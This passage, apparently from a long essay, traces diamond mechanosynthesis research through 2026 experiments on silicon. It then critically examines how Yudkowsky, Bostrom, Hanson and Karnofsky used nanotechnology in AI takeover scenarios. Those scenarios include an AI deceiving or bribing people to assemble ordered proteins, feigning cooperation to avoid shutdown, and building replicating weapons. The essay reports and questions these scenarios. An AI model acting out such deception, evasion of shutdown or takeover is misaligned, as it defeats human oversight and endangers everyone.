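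Moriarty and Freitas ended their debate by agreeing to stop arguing in public and work together, and to submit any important result to a journal whether it helped or hurt the case for mechanosynthesis. Moriarty added that reading *Nanosystems* more closely had made him more critical of Drexler's vision.

### Freitas and Merkle's plan

Freitas and Merkle had started working together on a nanofactory in the autumn of 2000, when both were at the company Zyvex. By 2010 their Nanofactory Collaboration had 25 participants at 13 institutions. The collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* divides the task into four capabilities: building diamond by mechanosynthesis, assembling the resulting parts under program control, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and designing the machines on computers.

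In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, an essay about AI risk, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) reconstructed what became of the plan. The collaborators hoped to make diamond parts, assemble them and run the process in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030. They missed the 2023 target by a wide margin, but their projection assumed funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. Until 2007, the whole effort received about $200,000 a year in donated time and equipment.

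*A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, published in 2008, provides the list of reactions that Smalley had asked Drexler for. It reports a three-year computer study, finished in September 2007, of 65 reaction sequences for building diamond and graphene. The sequences use nine tools. One removes hydrogen, one adds hydrogen, one places a pair of carbon atoms, and the other six are auxiliary. Together, the tools can rebuild and reload all nine. If the reactions work outside a computer, a "very, very short list" might be long enough.

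### A carbon pair on diamond

The tool that places carbon pairs received the most study. In their 2003 paper *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, Merkle and Freitas calculated that such tools should be stable in a vacuum. The tip is made of diamond-like cages in which two of the corner atoms are germanium or silicon instead of carbon. The carbon pair sits on those two atoms, which hold it less firmly than carbon would.

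In 2004 David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle calculated what would happen when this tip touched a bare diamond surface. titotal goes through their results. The energies are in electronvolts (eV), and one electronvolt is about 39 times k_B T at room temperature.

| Arrangement | Energy relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Tip holds the pair, away from the surface | 0 |
| Pair bonds to both tip and surface | about −3 eV |
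| Tip withdraws and leaves the pair behind | about +2 eV |
| Tip withdraws and takes the pair with it | 0 |

The first step is easy because contact with the surface releases about 3 eV. Leaving the pair there then takes about 5 eV. The microscope can supply that much energy by pulling, but it cannot control which bonds break, and pulling the pair back off the surface takes only about 3 eV. titotal estimates that the desired outcome takes about 1 eV more than the undesired one, although the rounded figures in the table suggest a difference closer to 2 eV.

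These figures quantify the sticky-fingers objection. For reliable release, the surface must bind the pair more strongly than the tip does, by about 28 k_B T, but here the tip binds it more strongly, by at least 39 k_B T. If the atoms had time to settle into their most stable arrangement, the pair would almost never stay on the diamond.

The atoms may not have that time when the tip is moving. Mann and his colleagues also simulated the tip's withdrawal, calculating the forces on the atoms and moving them in tiny steps. The germanium tip deposited the pair only one time in five, and the silicon tip failed every time. They argued that the moving atoms together had enough energy, about 17 eV, to get over the extra barrier occasionally. Moriarty said that a 20 per cent success rate in a simulation "does not bode well for an experiment".

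Two years later the same group modelled a surface of 200 atoms, using more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and reported a much better result. According to Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the germanium tip placed the pair successfully at room temperature and at 80 degrees above absolute zero. titotal found it odd that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time. This can happen because a chain under tension breaks at whichever link gives way first, and the pieces may then be too far apart to rejoin. But two simulations of the same tool had given success rates of 20 and 100 per cent, and only an experiment could show which was more accurate.

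The 2004 calculations also supported Drexler on accuracy, because the tip strayed by less than a bond length and so would reach its target. But they raised a new difficulty. Two tips that met end to end would fuse, and a tip that touched the side of another would pull off hydrogen and become unusable, so a factory would have to keep its tools well apart.

### Ten months on diamond

Moriarty led the experiments, which began at Nottingham in October 2008 with about $3 million for five years, largely from a British research council. He told titotal that after ten months his group had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of a diamond surface and had not placed anything on it.

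The main trouble was the tip, whose last few atoms often change when it touches something. On silicon, an experimenter can repair it by applying a voltage pulse or pressing it gently into the surface, which coats the end with fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back, which takes a long time. Diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare, whereas passing an electric current through a silicon wafer heats it to about 1,200°C and leaves large, atomically flat areas. Neither Smalley nor Drexler had mentioned problems like these in their letters, and calculating bond energies would not have revealed them.

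Moriarty's group moved to silicon and had more success. The atoms on one common silicon surface sit in tilted pairs, like seesaws. Using force alone, the group pushed on a pair with the microscope tip until it tilted the other way. This made a two-atom switch, but the group had not added or removed any atoms.

In 2023 titotal found hardly any work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013 and called the field "fairly dead", while defending it as honest research that had not worked out. That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from the journals, but Freitas and Merkle's part of the work had moved into a company.

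### Other uses of the probe

Other laboratories had meanwhile been rearranging atoms for their own reasons. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used mechanical contact to move selected single atoms vertically on a surface. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues, some from the same group, wrote patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and a surface. Moriarty would not have counted either as mechanosynthesis, because in his view the tool must have a known chemical structure, and nobody knew exactly which atoms were at the end of these tips.

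Hydrogen lithography is the most developed of these methods. Electrons from the tip knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a hydrogen-capped silicon surface, and a gas such as phosphine then reacts only at the bare sites. John Randall described this principle of removable caps in the 2007 roadmap. Researchers use the method to put phosphorus atoms into experimental quantum devices. It avoids the sticky fingers problem, but it works only with gases that react suitably, and it mostly produces flat patterns.

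### Carbon pairs on silicon, 2026

In 2008 the chemist Damian Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation, which was set up to develop diamondoid nanotechnology. In 2017 the Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation, which became CBN Nano Technologies. Allis gives this history in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* on his blog, Somewhereville. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on the company's two main papers of 2026.

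The company's microscope solves Moriarty's tip problem by reversing the usual arrangement. A flat silicon chip replaces the sharp tip, and tall tool molecules stand on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the chip. Chemists make these molecules in bulk, so the operator knows their structure. After using one, the operator moves to another instead of reloading the first. Moriarty had also asked how one tool could find another, and in this design each tool produces the image used to aim it.

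In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a tool with a cage-shaped body, three legs and a germanium atom at the top. A pair of carbon atoms was attached to the germanium, with a protective iodine atom above them. The team worked with a hydrogen-capped silicon chip in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

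The operator first knocks two hydrogen atoms off the chip with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive silicon atoms on either side of a groove. Another pulse, away from the site, strips the iodine from the tool. The operator then lines up the tool with the site, turns the voltage off and brings them together. If nothing happens, the operator tries again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper. Eventually one end of the carbon pair bonds to a silicon atom. As the tool withdraws, the bond to germanium breaks, and the free end of the pair swings over to the second silicon atom.

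The voltage is off during the carbon transfer, so mechanical motion alone drives the step. The biphenyl experiment that Jones had cited against Smalley was not purely mechanical, because its tip had to inject electrons. Cowie and colleagues also added a second carbon pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms, and arranged nine separate pairs in an X. They credit the mechanical removal of hydrogen atoms from silicon to an earlier company paper from December 2025. That removal is the basic step Moriarty had found missing twenty years before, though on silicon instead of diamond.

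Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon. It often left its carbon behind but also often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then made a second tool with carbon in place of the germanium and with shorter legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon pair onto a prepared site on capped silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
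| Second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Third pair, extending one of them to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Fourth pair, extending the other | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Carbon pair onto bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Silicon atom removed with the second tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Silicon atom removed with the second tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

In this reaction the tool let go of the carbon pair, which Smalley had claimed a tool could not do. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the tool holds the carbon slightly more tightly than the silicon does, with bond energies of 5.200 and 5.139 eV. At such a low temperature the difference is almost 180 times k_B T, so a simple comparison of bond strengths predicts that the pair would stay on the tool. Instead it went to the silicon 93 per cent of the time, which is surprising even from Drexler's side of the dispute.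 The calculation used small stand-in molecules, and the comparison leaves out the second bond that the pair forms as soon as it is free. This suggests that the energies for diamond might also be misleading, in either direction.

The results also give little support to Smalley's other objection, because one tool was enough and nothing held the surrounding atoms. The hydrogen caps kept those atoms from reacting, which made a large difference, as the same tool succeeded only 54 per cent of the time on bare silicon. Crowding did cause some errors. In 9 of the 351 attempts on capped silicon, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, perhaps because the tool bends sideways. The success rate was lowest at the most crowded site, where the new carbon may have bonded to the wrong chain, but 32 attempts are too few to be sure that success falls with crowding.

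Both papers come from a company that wants to sell the technology and has applied for patents on it. Blue and colleagues state that their data are not public. They identified the products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, but the images cannot show exactly what kind of bond formed. In July 2026 the company's researchers made the same carbon pairs another way, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene on silicon. This is a useful check, but replication by an independent laboratory would be better.

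Allis writes that the company has resolved the debate about feasibility. It has gone a long way towards resolving the debate about single reactions, but it has built nothing on diamond with its tools, and the largest structures in the two papers required placing or removing fewer than twenty atoms.

### Errors and speed

A success rate of 93 per cent is impressive for a first demonstration but far too low for a factory. The four carbon steps in the table would all succeed about 70 per cent of the time. A hundred steps at 93 per cent would all succeed about once in 1,400 tries, and Drexler's machines would need billions of steps. The silicon-removing tool succeeded 163 times in a row, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent.

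The operators look at the site after each attempt, which helps them find and correct errors. Blue and colleagues, for example, used the tool to remove a misplaced silicon atom. Freitas and Merkle's early design had no such check. *Mechanosynthesis*, an anonymous page of notes, records that its tip would have worked by dead reckoning, with no way to tell a correct placement from a misplaced pair or a failed attempt.

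Checking each placement is also slow. Cowie and colleagues do not say how long a placement takes, but they record a full image after each approach, and such images usually take minutes. At ten minutes per placement, Drexler's rate of a million operations per second would be 600 million times faster, and his arm would finish the X of nine carbon pairs in nine microseconds. According to the anonymous notes, an early paper predicted only one carbon pair per second for the germanium tip, because reloading the tip would be slow.

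Automation could remove some of the delay. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Software can aim a tip and interpret images continuously, but the microscope still has to scan the surface. To reach Drexler's rate, a machine would have to make most placements without scanning, which would require reactions that almost never fail.

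### Machines in solution

Chemists who build molecular machines in liquids have worked without the microscope. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a machine that works a little like a ribosome. A ring-shaped molecule moves along a molecular thread, picks off the thread's amino acids in order, and joins them into a chain. It joined three amino acids in about a day and a half, or roughly twelve hours per bond, which is some 40 billion times slower than Drexler's arm. A bacterial ribosome, which adds around 20 amino acids per second, is about 50,000 times slower than the arm.

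But Leigh's group ran about 10¹⁸ of these machines at once, the same number that Smalley's imaginary nanobots reached after 60 doublings, and obtained milligrams of product. The machines did not need to replicate themselves, because the group made them in bulk by ordinary chemistry. However, each machine can make only the sequence already on its thread, and it uses up the thread as it goes.

DNA offers more control over position. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich built an arm 25 nanometres long on a plate of folded DNA and steered it with electric fields. Under computer control in water, the arm moved between chosen positions within milliseconds, much faster than a scanning probe, and could carry molecules or small particles. But a DNA double helix is about two nanometres thick, more than ten times the length of a carbon–carbon bond, and far too flexible to select one atom on a surface.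 The arm can bring molecules close together, but their shape and reactivity still determine which bond forms.

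## How AI risk writers answered the dispute, 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all belonged at some time to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology argued about AI, life extension and nanotechnology. Smalley's *Scientific American* article seems to have drawn little reaction there, though the evidence is only two posts from a busy list. Finney found little new in the article. In December, Davis (2001), in *nanotech and self-replication discussion*, linked to the replies from Drexler's side and recommended them as "pleasant reading". Finney later criticized Drexler's letters, which shows that at least one reader kept an open mind.

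Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom has a well-known reply to Smalley, though both wrote a great deal online and a remark there would be easy to miss. Among prominent writers on the future of AI, Kurzweil was the one who answered him directly, complaining that Smalley denied both the promise and the peril of molecular assembly. Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014 each used nanotechnology in an account of how an AI might take over. Neither discussed Smalley's objections there, or the National Research Council's finding that nobody could yet predict how well such machines would work.

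### Fast minds and slow hands

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder covered the dangers of nanotechnology itself in another chapter, so Yudkowsky could concentrate on what an AI would do with it.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with speed. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and nerve signals travel at about half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics would allow a brain that thinks a million times faster than a human one. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours.

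Yudkowsky called it a failure of imagination to assume that such a mind could act only as fast as the people and machines that carry out its orders, because no law of nature makes physical operations slow. He cited *Nanosystems*, where Drexler had analysed manipulators that perform more than a million operations per second, and noted that this matched the millionfold increase in the speed of thought. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. It would put all its ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He wrote that molecular nanotechnology was the obvious candidate, "though there may be other ways".

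In one possible route that Yudkowsky sketched, the AI learns to design proteins that do chosen jobs. Commercial laboratories make the molecules, and a person whom the AI has paid or deceived combines them. The result is a crude machine that works in water and, like a ribosome, follows instructions from outside. The AI uses each machine to build a better one until it has self-replicating molecular nanotechnology "or beyond". He guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could solve the protein folding problem.

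He called the goal "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology qualifies because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are identical, ready-made parts available everywhere. An AI that had it could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goals, without needing robot armies or blackmail. People would die because their atoms are useful, whether or not the AI was hostile to them.

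Yudkowsky presented the route as something he had made up, and expected a mind with thousands of years to think to find a better one. Earlier in the chapter he had warned against stories of this kind, since each added detail makes a story less probable even when it sounds more convincing. If a plan has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, given that the earlier ones worked, the whole plan has only a 33 per cent chance. He answered that an AI would not be tied to one plan. He compared it to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to gain full control of a computer and tries another way in when one is closed.

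A later forum post, *Here is an example of a way that something could kill everyone*, offered the passage as a talking point but advised saving it for people who already knew some futurism. It called the passage "a very bizarre statement" for technology executives and AI researchers.

### The step from wet to dry

Yudkowsky avoided most of Smalley's 2001 objections by starting from proteins. Proteins fold and stick together without anything to grip them, so the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems do not arise. Smalley had also accepted, in the letters that Baum introduced, that a machine with something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry.

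Starting with biology only postpones Smalley's objection, because the crude machine must still build something better. The speeds that Yudkowsky took from *Nanosystems* are for stiff machinery working in a vacuum, and a water-based machine would somehow have to make the parts for it. Smalley had pressed the question of how in 2003, and Yudkowsky, like Drexler in 1981, gave the step a single sentence.

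Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would work out the missing chemistry, since a mind that runs a million times faster than ours would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in a week. But laboratories would not run any faster. If each round of making and testing new molecules takes three days, the AI gets only two rounds in a week, so its designs would have to be right almost the first time.

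Whether that is possible depends on how far calculation can replace experiment, and the history of diamond mechanosynthesis is discouraging. Simulations of the same tool disagreed widely, and calculated bond energies wrongly suggested that the 2026 experiments on silicon would fail. A superintelligence would presumably calculate much better, but nobody knows how much better, or whether it would still need hundreds of rounds of experiments. If it did, the work would take years instead of a week.

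Some of the danger would remain even if no wet machine could ever build a dry one. Bacteria copy themselves in water, some in about 20 minutes, and can kill people. But the AI would lose the ability to work with metals and semiconductors at high speed, which would remove most of Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that it could remake the solar system.

He also argued, without relying on chemistry, that designers of a safe AI should assume it will have absolute power, because a design that would hurt people if the AI had magic is a bad design anyway. This is sound engineering, just as a bank should design its vault for a more skilled burglar than it expects. But the bank's precaution is not evidence that such burglars exist, and the engineering rule does not help estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Readers who used the rule to forecast a catastrophe still needed the missing chemistry.

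Yudkowsky also wrote, in defending the possibility of a safe AI, that calling anything impossible is an enormously strong claim. Drexler's side had argued the same way for assemblers. But a scenario in which an AI has to build an assembler within a week depends on much more than assemblers being possible.

### What AlphaFold tested

Part of the scenario has since come true without a superintelligence. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from the London company DeepMind, predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. That largely solved the problem of predicting how a single protein folds. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins on computers.

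Almost six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has built an assembler from proteins. This counts against the 2008 chapter if it is read as claiming that folding was the main obstacle and that the rest would follow in days. The scenario also needs proteins that perform chosen tasks together, which takes more than predicting their structures. Chemists have become much better at designing such proteins, but they still usually have to make and test many candidates.

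This is a weak test of Yudkowsky's main claim, however. His week-long scenario begins when an intelligence far beyond ours becomes able to solve the problem, and that intelligence then does everything else, whereas AlphaFold only predicts structures. Drexler had also argued in 1981 that engineers could design proteins without solving the prediction problem, so by his reasoning a solution should not have made a decisive difference. AlphaFold does show that software can master a problem in molecular science that had resisted researchers for fifty years. That makes the opening of Yudkowsky's scenario more believable than it was in 2008, but the step from wet to dry chemistry is as uncertain as before.

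### Hanson on factories and supply chains

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky expected this to happen mainly because he thought an AI could rewrite its own program, or take over or rent far more computers. Nanotechnology was not one of his main reasons, but it came up when they discussed what the AI could do next.

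Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to explain why some technologies concentrate power. He thought someone who took a modern computer back to 1950 could not conquer the world with it, because making more would require a long chain of chip factories. A nanofactory is different because it "swallows its own supply chain", so its owner could make as many more as the raw materials allowed. He added that a laboratory that improves batteries by 50 per cent today gets a news story, and the improvement may never reach the market. If factories could rebuild everything within minutes, the same result might set off a military crisis.

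Yudkowsky qualified this argument. Factories can be partly self-replicating, making 50 or 99 per cent of their own parts and buying the rest, such as expensive chips, so countries might approach full replication gradually and at about the same time. A country with replicating machines would also still have to design its weapons, and on this point Yudkowsky criticised *Nanosystems*. He found Drexler's assumptions properly conservative except about debugging, where Drexler supposed that a broken component fails at once, visibly and without side effects. This is a programmer's criticism, and a good one, because a factory with billions of parts could fail in many ways that go unnoticed. It suggests that by 2008 Yudkowsky had looked for weak points in Drexler's book and found the worst of them in the engineering, not in the chemistry that Smalley had criticised.

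Hanson doubted the whole picture of a self-sufficient factory. In an essay from 1999 that he reposted for the debate, he argued that futurists underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. Drexler's factory would need complete automation, including quality control, waste management and error recovery, and Hanson thought that this required AI far beyond anything then available. He also denied that production naturally becomes more local. In plants that process bulk materials, output grows with volume while the cost of the equipment grows roughly with surface area. If Q is output and C is cost, then

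C ∝ Q^(2/3), so C / Q ∝ Q^(−1/3)

and a plant with a thousand times the output makes each unit for about a tenth of the equipment cost. Small local factories would struggle to compete with that.

The formula fits tanks and pipes because their cost depends on their walls and their capacity on the space inside. A nanofactory would be filled with machinery, so making it larger might bring no such saving. Hanson's point about automation is stronger, but it applies mainly to nanofactories that arrive before advanced AI, since an AI capable of taking over the world could presumably handle quality control.

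He then argued that, in the takeover scenario, the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with good social skills could invent cover stories or offer bribes, and that ordering proteins from a laboratory would not look suspicious. Hanson answered that it might take "more than a few mail-order proteins" to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why, arguing that ribosomes are "reasonably general molecular factories" and can replicate themselves.

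That overstates what ribosomes can do. They make only proteins and are themselves partly RNA, so a ribosome cannot build another ribosome. A cell copies its ribosomes using many other molecules and a supply of energy and food. Yudkowsky could have accurately said that cells are replicating factories, but cells make the same limited range of materials that Smalley had listed.

In his last word on the subject, Hanson said he only wanted to point out how extreme the assumed intelligence was. A week-old box that had visibly done nothing but order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into a tiny industry more powerful than the rest of the world. He questioned how anyone or anything could learn so much so soon. He did not say that the industry was physically impossible, so his doubt would remain even if Smalley was wrong about every reaction.

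### Superweapons without a design

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began a six-week discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. Their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) hardly mentions nanotechnology, which Tallinn names once in a list of other things that might get out of control. Its near-absence is informative because they did discuss how an AI would gain physical power.

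Karnofsky argued that people would build AI as a tool that gives advice, much as Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn answered that someone could easily attach a small program that acts on the advice. The program might keep asking the AI which data packets to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that an AI that could only send data would not necessarily achieve as much as "a well-funded, able-bodied human". But he thought the argument was probably correct that a superior mind would work out how to overpower us, as humans had worked out how to kill elephants.

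Karnofsky went further. He expected such a tool to be able to design "superweapons" before it could improve its own program, and thought a week's lead over everyone else would be enough for its owner to take control of the world. Karnofsky, the sceptic in this exchange, therefore accepted the physical step that Hanson had found hardest to believe, and disagreed with Tallinn about whether the AI or a human would be in charge. The superweapons serve the same purpose as the assembler in Yudkowsky's story, but Karnofsky did not explain what they would be or how the owner would make them, so chemists had no mechanism to dispute.

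Other people interested in AI risk wanted more believable mechanisms. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum post from the first half of 2014, asked for suggestions and added that "limited involvement of advanced nanotechnology and quantum computers would be appreciated". It also welcomed partial ideas, such as taking control of a self-driving car over the internet. One commenter replied with a list of their own posts, including "Questions regarding the nanotechnology-AI-risk conjunction".

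### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to far more people than the mailing lists and blogs had. He described possible AI "superpowers", including strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide from November 2014, explains that he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

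His takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then does most of the improving and gains whatever superpowers it lacked. Next it prepares in secret, forming a long-term plan and pretending to cooperate so that nobody shuts it down. Finally it acts openly, because people can no longer stop it.

Nanotechnology matters most in the last two phases. In Bostrom's example, the AI secretly develops a weapon based on self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology. Because the weapon could replicate, a very small stock would be enough, leaving little for anyone to detect before the AI used it. Nanofactories could then produce the means of killing people everywhere at once. Bostrom also imagines an AI too confident to bother attacking. People would die as a side effect when it used nanofactories and assemblers to cover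 the Earth with power plants, computers and launch sites, perhaps within weeks.

Bostrom reprinted Yudkowsky's route from proteins to nanotechnology. He thought that only two steps required more than human intelligence: designing the proteins at the start and progressing from primitive to advanced nanotechnology at the end. The steps that relied on other people, he thought, needed no more cunning than internet fraudsters show every day. Smalley's objections apply to the same two steps, which Bostrom explained by assuming that the AI would have the technology research superpower.

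By definition, an AI with the superpower is better at research than the whole of civilisation, so it would develop advanced nanotechnology before humans did, if anyone could. But the definition doesn't establish that the technology is possible, or that the AI would need months rather than decades to develop it.

Bostrom answered more carefully that his argument did not depend on the details of a superintelligence's plan. He warned readers against fixing on them, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could. He believed he could conclude, "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt", that one without equals or safeguards would probably turn the Earth's resources to its own purposes. He also described ways it could gain power without new weapons, such as manipulating politics and financial markets or hacking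 existing arsenals, though he thought these might be slower than machinery working at molecular speed.

Offering several routes makes the argument less dependent on any one of them. If an AI had five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 67 per cent. But the routes in Bostrom's book are not independent, because all of them require the AI to act for some time without being caught, and several require it to get by without human workers afterwards. He also gave little reason to prefer 20 per cent to 2 per cent, which would lower the overall chance to about 10 per cent. In 2002 he had assumed that a superintelligence would have the power to carry out its plans. By 2014 he had illustrated this assumption in detail, but he still relied on a general belief about what intelligence can do, and nanotechnology was the most vivid example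 of it.

Both men also continued to treat nanotechnology as a danger in its own right. Yudkowsky feared that molecular computers would be powerful enough for someone to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it well enough to make it safe. He therefore wanted a safe AI to come before nanotechnology. In 2014 Bostrom preferred the same order because a safe superintelligence could help control nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy (2015) interviewed Bostrom about catastrophic risks, and they discussed nanotechnology research as well as AI.

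### Four jobs for one technology

Nanotechnology serves four purposes in these scenarios, and Smalley's objections threaten some more than others. The table shows what would remain available to an AI if molecular machines could work only in water, with the materials that living things use.

| Job | How the scenarios use nanotechnology | What wet machines could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Killing or disabling people | A replicating weapon that starts from a tiny stock | Much of it, since living germs already replicate and kill |
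| Turning access to information into physical power | Purchased molecules become a first crude machine, which builds better ones | The crude machine, but perhaps not its successors |
| Replacing the human economy | Nanofactories make power plants, computers and more nanofactories | Very little, since these need metals and semiconductors |
| Acting too fast for a response | Millions of operations per second and repeated doubling | Doubling in under an hour, but with much slower operations |

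Yudkowsky and Bostrom emphasized how an AI would kill people, the part of their scenarios that depends least on Drexler being right. They passed quickly over how it would replace the human economy, which depends most on his being right. An AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, so if it killed everyone before it could maintain power stations and make new processors, its own hardware would soon fail. Nanofactories would solve this problem. Without them, the AI would have to keep people alive or wait until ordinary robots could run mines, factories and power grids. Waiting would give people years to notice, and the AI would lose its advantage in speed.

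## Nanotechnology as a lower bound on AI's power, 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky kept using the route from mail-order proteins to molecular machines after AlphaFold 2. On 15 September 2021 he called its end product "diamondoid bacteria" on Twitter. Two years later, titotal searched for the phrase and found no earlier use online and no results in Google Scholar. It was Yudkowsky's new name for the free-living replicator of *Engines of Creation*, though it sounds like an established scientific term. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes AI risk seriously, gave the phrase as an example of how unreal the subject can feel, and the critic Émile Torres called it "patently ridiculous".

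The phrase became widely known through "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 points that Yudkowsky published in June 2022 to explain why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. In the second point, an AI follows the 2008 route to a crude first nanofactory, whose successors build the diamondoid bacteria. The bacteria live on sunlight and take carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They might join into tiny rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the world. They then enter people's blood, hide, and "strike on a timer".

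Yudkowsky had told a version about ten years earlier with two more generations of machines between the first crude one and the diamondoid ones. The 2022 version has fewer stages, so it explains even less about how wet machines would make dry ones.

The difficulty with the story is the chemistry; energy does not rule it out. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram. A diamond cube one micrometre wide weighs about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so making one takes about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ joules. Full sunlight delivers about 10⁻⁹ watts to its upper face. A machine of that size using a tenth of the light could collect enough energy for a copy in about 20 minutes, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to copy itself.

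### What a lower bound has to show

Yudkowsky called the diamondoid bacteria story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. He meant that a superintelligence could do at least this much, because he could think of it himself, but would probably find a better method.

A lower bound needs evidence. If nobody can make diamondoid bacteria, or an AI would need decades to make them, the story sets no lower bound on what an AI could do. Yudkowsky supported it by appealing to detailed analyses of what nanotechnology could physically achieve, which chiefly means *Nanosystems*. He therefore has the burden of proof for this route, and his readers face every open question in Drexler's book. Replying that a superintelligence would find another way assumes the general claim that the example was supposed to support.

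But refuting the nanotechnology example would not refute the general claim either. On the forum LessWrong, readers of titotal's investigation debated this point using a parable. Someone predicts that a saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever people ask how, says the saboteur will blow up the boiler. Then an engineer shows that the boiler cannot explode. One reader thought this should not measurably change the forecast, since the boiler was only an illustration. Another replied that people choose their clearest examples, so the failure of one should lower confidence at least a little.

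The second reader was right, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of the size of the change. If H is the claim that a superintelligence could quickly overpower humanity and F is the failure of the best-known example, then

P(H | F) = P(F | H) P(H) / [P(F | H) P(H) + P(F | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident of H, and thinks the example has a 30 per cent chance of failing if H is true and a 70 per cent chance if H is false. If the example fails, their confidence should fall to about 79 per cent. These inputs are invented, and someone who thinks the example has little to do with H would lower their confidence less.

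Most of "AGI Ruin" would still hold without nanotechnology, since its other points are largely about why an AI would have harmful goals and why its makers would fail to correct them. The claim that the end would come suddenly, from an AI that no longer needed human industry, would be weaker. One LessWrong reader called "easy" nanotechnology central to the version in which everyone dies without warning. An AI that had to build ordinary robots and power stations first would leave many more signs of what it was doing.

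### "Grey goo is unlikely"

In April 2023 the pseudonymous blogger bhauth published "Grey goo is unlikely", the most detailed chemical attack on this scenario. The post continued, in a debate about AI, the argument from the letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* twenty years earlier. It opens with three quotations: Yudkowsky's passage on diamondoid bacteria, Smalley's statement that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme", and a complaint that Smalley had "made up an unworkable approach and argued against it".

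bhauth largely took Smalley's side, with better reasons. To control a reaction, a machine has to grip particular molecules, help them react and let go. Enzymes do this by changing shape, which requires some weak internal bonds that can break and re-form. Those bonds do not survive high temperatures, and at ordinary temperatures they leave the enzyme shaking so much that a stiff arm could not aim it accurately. Cells avoid the problem by making chains, which they can hold by one end and then fold. A machine that still needed enzymes, ribosomes and chemical fuel would gain little from having arms as well.

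Removing the water creates other difficulties. The stickiness that Feynman had foreseen would make the parts of a dry microscopic machine clump together. Gas would leak into the machine's internal vacuum whenever it took in material, and pumping the gas out might use more energy than the machine had available. Building diamond requires fragments so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme used to make them. Nothing can remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so bhauth asked how a replicator with a diamond shell would open to divide.

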